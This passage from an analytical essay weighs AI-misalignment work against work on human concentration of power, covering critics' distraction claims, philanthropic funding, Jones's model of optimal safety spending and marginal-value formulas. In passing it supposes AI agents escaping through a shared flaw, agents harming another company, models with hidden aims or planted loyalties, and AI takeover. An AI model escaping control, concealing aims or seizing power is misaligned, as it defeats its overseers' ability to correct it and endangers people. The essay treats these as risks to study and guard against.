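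Critics also complain about whom politicians and journalists listen to. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone, and his posts set off weeks of debate. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who says the news treats industry insiders as the experts and puts the industry's critics in a "sceptics box". According to MDZ's *Por qué el discurso apocalíptico de la IA*, Gebru thinks politicians now draft bills from company press releases without asking mathematicians what the announcements mean. Drafting bills this way may well produce bad laws about advanced AI, but that is a different problem from neglecting discrimination.

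Specialists, at least, don't seem to focus mainly on misalignment. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three kinds of AI risk that most worried them for the years to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 per cent, and centralisation of power second, chosen by 23.5 per cent. The short period probably made experts less likely to choose misalignment, which many people expect to become dangerous later.

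The laws cover centralisation of power least. The AI Act exempts military uses, and SB 53 might not cover a bloodless coup. Governments' reluctance to limit themselves seems to explain this gap better than distraction by misalignment does, since the same legislators found time to address chatbots and prices.

### Whose money it was

Müller and Spielkamp think the distribution of funding shows that concern about misalignment distracts from human abuses. They cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had directed to AI safety, a figure from a 2023 LessWrong post. But a large sum for one cause doesn't show that another cause lost that money. The funder also supports global health and farm animal welfare, and if it stopped worrying about misalignment, those causes seem more likely to gain funding than efforts to address biased hiring software.

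Grants to groups that study present harms are a better test. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after months of headlines about extinction, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. These few grants rule out a sudden collapse in funding, but they are three years old and can't show what has happened since.

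Concern about misalignment more plausibly diverts public money, because one government research budget can pay for work on either misalignment or human abuses. Müller and Spielkamp give the example of the UK's Alignment Project, which several governments and companies support. The concern may also affect what researchers study. Strauss and colleagues found that corporate safety papers concentrate on alignment, though companies have little reason anyway to publish research on harms their own products cause.

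The argument that alignment research diverts money applies best to work on human power grabs. That work depends on many of the same donors as alignment research, and on the same few dozen people who decide on grants. When they spend an afternoon assessing an alignment proposal on hidden aims, they have less time for one about military command. The critics who talk most about distraction mostly care about discrimination and labour, which other foundations fund. Their argument may therefore be stronger for work on power grabs, which they rarely mention.

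### Shared demands and different remedies

People who worry about misaligned AI and people who worry about its owners often want the same laws, such as disclosure rules, independent audits and the protection for whistleblowers that Narayanan and Kapoor also favour. Liability would also serve both groups. If OpenAI had to pay for whatever its agents did to Hugging Face, it would have a reason to supervise its tests and train agents that respect limits. An auditor already searching the training data for hidden aims could check it for racial bias as well.

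Müller and Spielkamp accept that the two kinds of work could inform each other, but think longtermism hinders this. They argue that if we multiply even a 1 per cent chance of extinction by all the people who might ever live, the result exceeds any harm to people today, and rights become something to trade away. They also object that the 1 per cent figure is only somebody's opinion.

The complaint about future generations is a fair criticism of some longtermists, but the fear of AI takeover doesn't depend on counting future people. If a takeover would kill half of everyone alive, as Greenblatt estimates, a 1 per cent chance of takeover means 40 million expected deaths among people living now. Under longtermism, a permanent dictatorship would also count as heavily as misalignment. The objection about opinions is stronger, but it applies equally to estimates of the risk of an AI-enabled coup.

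The two concerns do conflict over secrecy. Suppose a company's agents escape through a flaw that its rivals' systems share. People worried about more escapes may want only a few security staff to know the details, while people worried about the company's conduct will want its victims and the press to see them, because otherwise nobody can check the company's account. Publishing the details once the rivals have fixed the flaw would mostly satisfy both groups, provided the company doesn't set the deadline. Compromise is harder when officials invoke national security. In Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*, a report of an interview with CNN, Gebru warns that invoking it can take decisions about AI out of public debate altogether.

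The two concerns also conflict over who may build and use the strongest systems. Sara Hooker, an AI researcher who co-founded the company Adaption, argues in NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk* that a slowdown would let a few large companies dictate the pace to everyone else. She has a commercial interest in wide access, but companies that asked for a pause while keeping their lead would gain from it. Open models aren't a complete answer. Scott (2026) compares an open letter supporting them with one calling for government-backed management of the most advanced AI, and thinks both leave corporate power in place. Customisable models would spread everywhere while a few companies kept the best systems and the data centres.

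Scott also expects that government-backed management would leave the government unable to write rules for those companies without their help. Requiring a licence to train the most powerful models would carry this danger. It would let a regulator stop a careless developer, which is what people who fear misalignment want, but the biggest companies could most easily afford to comply, and the regulator would rely on them for information. Legislators could at least ensure that a company can't use its licence as a defence when someone sues it for harm its AI has done.

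## How much to spend and how to divide it

Donors would have less reason to choose between alignment and human misuse of power if there were enough money for both. The Stanford economist Charles Jones has tried to estimate how much would be enough.

### Jones's estimate of the total

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 per cent of its GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. Many experts think advanced AI poses at least as large a risk over the next decade or two, so a similar sacrifice might be reasonable.

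American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that rate, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, that comes to roughly 5 per cent of GDP a year, provided the money removes the whole risk. The calculation counts only people alive today.

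In Jones's model, a typical person divides their income between consumption and reducing a single risk of extinction, which arrives after about ten years. At the best split, the last dollar spent on safety does as much good as the last dollar spent on anything else. This gives

$$\frac{s}{1-s}=\eta\times\delta\times v$$

Here *s* is the share of income that goes to safety, δ is the risk of extinction, and *v* is the value of the rest of a person's life, measured in years of consumption. The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. Jones's cautious values are 0.01 for η, 1 per cent for δ and 180 for *v*. Their product is 1.8 per cent.

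For the full calculation, he has to assume how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. In his baseline, half of the 1 per cent risk is impossible to remove with any amount of money, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the rest.

| Assumptions | Best share of GDP to spend each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
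| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| One future generation, as numerous as people today, also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random. The best share to spend averaged 8.1 per cent, and it was at least 1 per cent in about two thirds of the runs. But in 33.1 per cent of runs the best share was zero, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it.

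Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school, puts one per cent of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year. The rough guess of $1.8 billion for philanthropic spending on AI safety in 2026 is about 0.6 per cent of that amount.

### A cost that seems to be missing

Jones's baseline result, spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years, looks too high on his own figures. It would cost about 1.6 years' GDP, or $134,000 per person, and cut the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth only about $33,000 per person. The March 2025 version of the model seems to compare the benefit with one year of lost consumption, although the spending lasts ten.

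If we count the cost of all ten years and change nothing else, the best amount to spend at the baseline is zero. Spending is worthwhile only when the risk is above about 2.4 per cent. At 5 per cent, the median answer in Grace and colleagues' survey of AI researchers, the best amount is about 8 per cent of GDP. So the recommended total depends even more on the disputed probability than it does in Jones's table.

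Current spending may still be too low. Jones assumes that the first billion dollars removes hardly more risk than a billion spent much later, but the best opportunities are usually taken first. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, so a 1 per cent risk to all of them is an expected loss of $34 trillion. If doubling this year's $1.8 billion removed even one ten-thousandth of that risk, the benefit would be $3.4 billion. There is therefore a fairly strong case for spending more, though only a weak one for any particular share of GDP.

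Other economists and philosophers also favour spending more. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that society should be willing to give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year to avoid the risk, even on the AI researcher Yann LeCun's very low estimates of it. But their figure is for a payment that guarantees a good outcome, and no such guarantee is available. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more government spending on preventing catastrophes. They think a democratic government shouldn't rely on the longtermist argument, because it would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now.

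### Objections to the total

Governments act as though each life is worth less than $10 million when everyone might die together. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, accepts Jones's main conclusion but compares his numbers with American spending on asteroid defence. She estimates that spending about $3 billion halved the risk of a devastating impact, reducing it by 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years. For a population of 340 million, that implies a value of about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the comparable figure in Jones's model.

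People may care less about extinction than about the same number of separate deaths. But only 9 per cent of American adults in a 2023 survey thought NASA shouldn't work on asteroid defence, so they may just find tiny probabilities hard to judge. Low spending in the past is better evidence about what governments will pay than about what they should pay. Chevalier also expects countries to leave the cost to one another, since a country that prevents extinction protects everyone else for free. Worse, if one country slows its AI companies down, another may see a reason to speed its own up.

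In a discussion of Jones's paper, Lashkari doubted that spending on safety can be separated from slowing AI down, because most proposals for reducing the risk would involve both. He estimated that investment in AI was about 1 per cent of American GDP, so even Jones's minimum would have matched everything companies were spending to build AI. At that scale, much of the cost would probably come from AI that companies didn't build or sell, and very little from researchers' salaries.

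The economist Joshua Gans, in *I think we will be ok*, goes further, saying that a drastic slowdown is the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence. He thinks a slowdown won't happen because AI is too valuable. He also thinks this value protects us, because we won't threaten a system we profit from, so it will have no reason to kill us in self-defence. He would give more attention to malicious people, who can do harm with weaker systems. But his argument covers only self-defence, not an AI that would kill us to get land and energy.

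The forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (factors of ten) discusses Jones's paper. One reader of the post feared that a sudden $100 billion a year would do more harm than good, since many people in the field already accuse one another of making the risk worse. Jones's model rules this out by assuming that more spending always lowers the risk.

Another reader pointed out that good global health charities save a life for about $5,000, one 2,000th of the value Jones uses. A donor who could give to either cause should apply that stricter standard. At $5,000 each, eight billion lives are worth $40 trillion, and a 1 per cent risk to them is an expected loss of $400 billion. Doubling the $1.8 billion would have to remove almost half a per cent of the risk to do as well as the health charities. That seems achievable for the next doubling, but much less so for spending on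 the scale of Jones's baseline.

### Too little and too much at once

We can't use any of this to decide how to divide the money. The risk in Jones's model includes terrorists with an engineered virus as well as hostile AI, so even a correct total wouldn't be a budget for alignment alone. He also counts only deaths, so his model would record no loss from a permanent dictatorship that killed no one. Lashkari asks about catastrophes that don't kill people, and one of his examples is the concentration of economic and political power.

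Suppose the ideal budget were $20 billion for alignment and $10 billion for preventing human seizures of power, and the actual budgets were $1 billion and $20 million. Alignment would have 5% of its ideal budget and the other problem would have 0.2%, so the next dollar would probably do more good on the second. Alignment can therefore be underfunded and still get too large a share of the money.

More resources for alignment also need not come from work on power concentration. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Li Gan (2026) asks where an AI company should find more computing power for safety research. In the reference case, the company uses half of its computing power to make AI more capable, 45 per cent to serve customers and 5 per cent for safety. Moving a moderate amount from customers to safety, mostly early on, lowers the chance of losing control of AI from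 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the initial danger is smaller. These percentages follow from the paper's assumptions and are not forecasts.

Taking computing power for alignment from capability research sometimes does less harm than taking it from customers, because slowing the research hurts customers little if they couldn't have used the computing power it would later free. Gan finds this is true of a company resembling one leading laboratory, which spends at least 73 per cent of its computing budget on things other than serving paying customers. Either way, customers or capability researchers would lose out. Somebody drafting rules for military robots needs very little computing power, and competes with alignment mainly for donations, recruits and grant-makers' time.

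### What one more person adds

For those contested resources, we can turn 80,000 Hours' method into a formula. Let *p* be the probability of a catastrophe and *D* the harm it would do, so that the expected harm is *p* × *D*. Suppose that increasing the number of people working on it by 1 per cent always removes *t* per cent of that harm. If *N* people already work on the problem, one more person is a proportional increase of 1/*N*, and therefore

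$$\text{marginal value}=\frac{p\times D\times t}{N}$$

In an illustrative case, misalignment has a probability of 10 per cent and 1,000 people working on it, while power concentration has a probability of 5 per cent and 50 people. If *D* and *t* are the same for both, *p*/*N* is 0.0001 for misalignment and 0.001 for power concentration. The next person would therefore do ten times as much good working on power concentration, even though it is half as likely.

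If we also count 5,000 judges, journalists, officials and others who already guard against abuses of power, *N* for power concentration rises from 50 to 5,050 and *p*/*N* falls to about 0.00001. The next person then does ten times as much good on alignment as on power concentration. They would do equal good on either problem if *N* for power concentration were 500, which means counting the equivalent of 450 of those 5,000 people.

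Choosing whom to count shouldn't change the answer, because 80,000 Hours usually counts only people who work on a problem directly and lowers *t* to allow for everyone else. If the other 5,000 people do equally useful work, doubling the 50 specialists raises the total effort by only 1 per cent, so *t* for the specialists is about a hundred times smaller, and the marginal value is the same whichever group we count. The answer depends on whether a judge or an election monitor would actually obstruct someone who had an AI workforce.

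Uncertainty about this favours the smaller field, at least at first. If someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that 50 is the right number and a 90 per cent chance that it is 5,050, the average of *p*/*N* for power concentration is about 0.00011, still slightly higher than for misalignment. Even a small chance that hardly anyone is doing useful work on a problem greatly raises the expected value of the first few people who join. But the formula omits the chance that their work backfires, and even a small chance of that could cancel out the gain.

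The advantage also shrinks as people move. Once 50 newcomers have doubled the field, the next recruit adds half as much as the first did. With the narrower count, dividing the 1,050 people in proportion to *p* × *D* × *t* would put 700 on misalignment and 350 on power concentration. So 300 alignment researchers could usefully switch, but most should stay.

### How far tractability could differ

Setting *t* equal for both problems is a simplification, but there is some reason to think it isn't wildly wrong. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* treats a problem as normal if doubling the effort gives a 10 per cent chance of success. Doubling the effort would almost certainly solve a problem ten times as tractable, and such problems are rare. A problem ten times less tractable would need about a thousand times the effort to reach the same 10 per cent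 chance, and most problems that people can solve at all are easier than that.

But a hundredfold range is wide enough to reverse a tenfold advantage. The argument also depends on logarithmic returns, which a commenter called an assumption for people who know nothing about a problem's structure. Increasing spending from $1 million to $2 million would have done almost nothing to produce and distribute a Covid vaccine, whereas increasing it from $100 billion to $200 billion could have helped. If preventing a coup requires changing the law in several countries, the first hundred people working on it may achieve very little until there are a thousand.

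Another commenter had looked into adaptation to extreme heat as a cause for donors and found no organisations to give to. A field may be empty because there is nothing useful to do in it, or because nobody has built organisations that could use the money. Power concentration has a handful of organisations, so a donor can at least start giving.

### Alignment and checks on power as two hurdles

The formula treats the two catastrophes separately, but a good future requires avoiding both. Let *A* be the chance that alignment succeeds, and *G* the chance that power stays under some kind of check if it does. Then

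$$\text{chance of a good outcome}=A\times G$$

If *A* is 0.9 and *G* is 0.7, the chance of a good outcome is 63 per cent. Raising *G* by one percentage point adds 0.9 points to that chance, while raising *A* by one point adds only 0.7. If *A* is 0.3 instead, raising *G* by one point adds only 0.3 points, while raising *A* by one point still adds 0.7.

This is the arithmetic behind the claim that alignment has to come first, but it only compares points. Someone deciding what to work on also needs to know how many points they could add. Suppose, as in the formula for marginal value, that each proportional increase in effort removes the same share of the remaining chance of failure. That chance is 1 − *A* for alignment and 1 − *G* for checks on power. The table compares the good the next person would do on power concentration with the good they would do on alignment, again with 1,000 people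 on alignment and *G* at 0.7.

| Chance that alignment succeeds | 50 people on power concentration | 5,050 people on power concentration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 77 times as much | 0.8 times as much |
| 0.3 | 3.7 times as much | 0.04 times as much |

If only 50 people are effectively working on power concentration, the next person does more good by joining them, even if alignment will probably fail. If 5,050 people are already working on it, the next person does more good on alignment, though only slightly more if alignment is likely to succeed anyway.

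We can also use the model to calculate how much harm would make alignment research not worthwhile. With *A* at 0.9 and *G* at 0.7, an extra point of *A* is a net loss if it lowers *G* by more than about 0.8 points, for instance because dictators gain a more reliable tool. With *A* at 0.3, it would have to lower *G* by more than 2.3 points. People who are more optimistic about alignment should therefore worry more about helping dictators.

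Optimists and pessimists about AI mostly disagree about *p* and *A*, and Carlsmith's low and high values for his premises already gave answers that differed by a factor of forty. People who believe existing institutions would hold set *G* high and count many of the judges and journalists in *N*. Those who think a company with a huge lead could do as it liked agree that the danger is great, but set *t* close to zero. People also disagree about *D*, because a coup in one country does much less harm than a dictatorship over everyone. *A* × *G* leaves out this difference because it treats every failure as equally bad.

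Published rankings imply some of these beliefs. 80,000 Hours ranks both loss of control of AI and the use of AI to concentrate power among the most pressing problems, although it counts about 1,000 people working on loss of control and a few dozen on power concentration. If it thinks an extra person does roughly equal good on each, it must believe that *p* × *D* × *t* is nearly 30 times as large for misalignment. The difference could come from greater probability, greater harm or better opportunities to help. But the ranking is coarse and may hide big differences between the two problems.

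### Shared work, skills and hedging

Both models assume each person works on one problem. But someone who builds audits that detect both accidental misalignment and planted loyalties reduces both risks, so the value of their work is the sum of the two benefits. With the first set of illustrative numbers, a person half as effective as a specialist on each problem would do more than five times as much good as a pure alignment researcher. Modestly changing an existing alignment project may therefore be worth more than changing careers completely.

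Swoboda and colleagues examine a much stronger argument for relying on shared work. According to this argument, AI can threaten humanity's existence only through human failings, such as recklessness or malice, and we already have good reasons to reduce those failings, so there is little need to devote significant resources to AI takeover. They consider the last step debatable, and the formula shows why. Even if two kinds of work reduce the same risk and one has other benefits, the next person might still achieve a lot by working on the other. A company run by careful and decent people could still miss an AI's hidden aim if nobody had invented a test for it.

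People also can't move between fields as easily as money can. 80,000 Hours thinks the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median person, and Todd advises that a great economist shouldn't drop everything to become a biologist. An outstanding interpretability researcher who would make a mediocre constitutional lawyer could lose that tenfold advantage by moving. The calculation is different for a student who hasn't specialised, or a lawyer who was planning to retrain as a programmer to work on alignment.

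Finally, the formulas need a single number for each input, and nobody has good ones. Lashkari raises the possibility of instead choosing the division that does best under the least favourable plausible probabilities. This usually leads to splitting effort between alignment and checks on power, since putting everything into alignment, say, does badly if the real danger is a president misusing AI. A researcher has only one career and can't hedge much, but a foundation can pay for both kinds of work and move its money when it learns, for example, that independent auditors can find planted loyalties or that no company will let them look.
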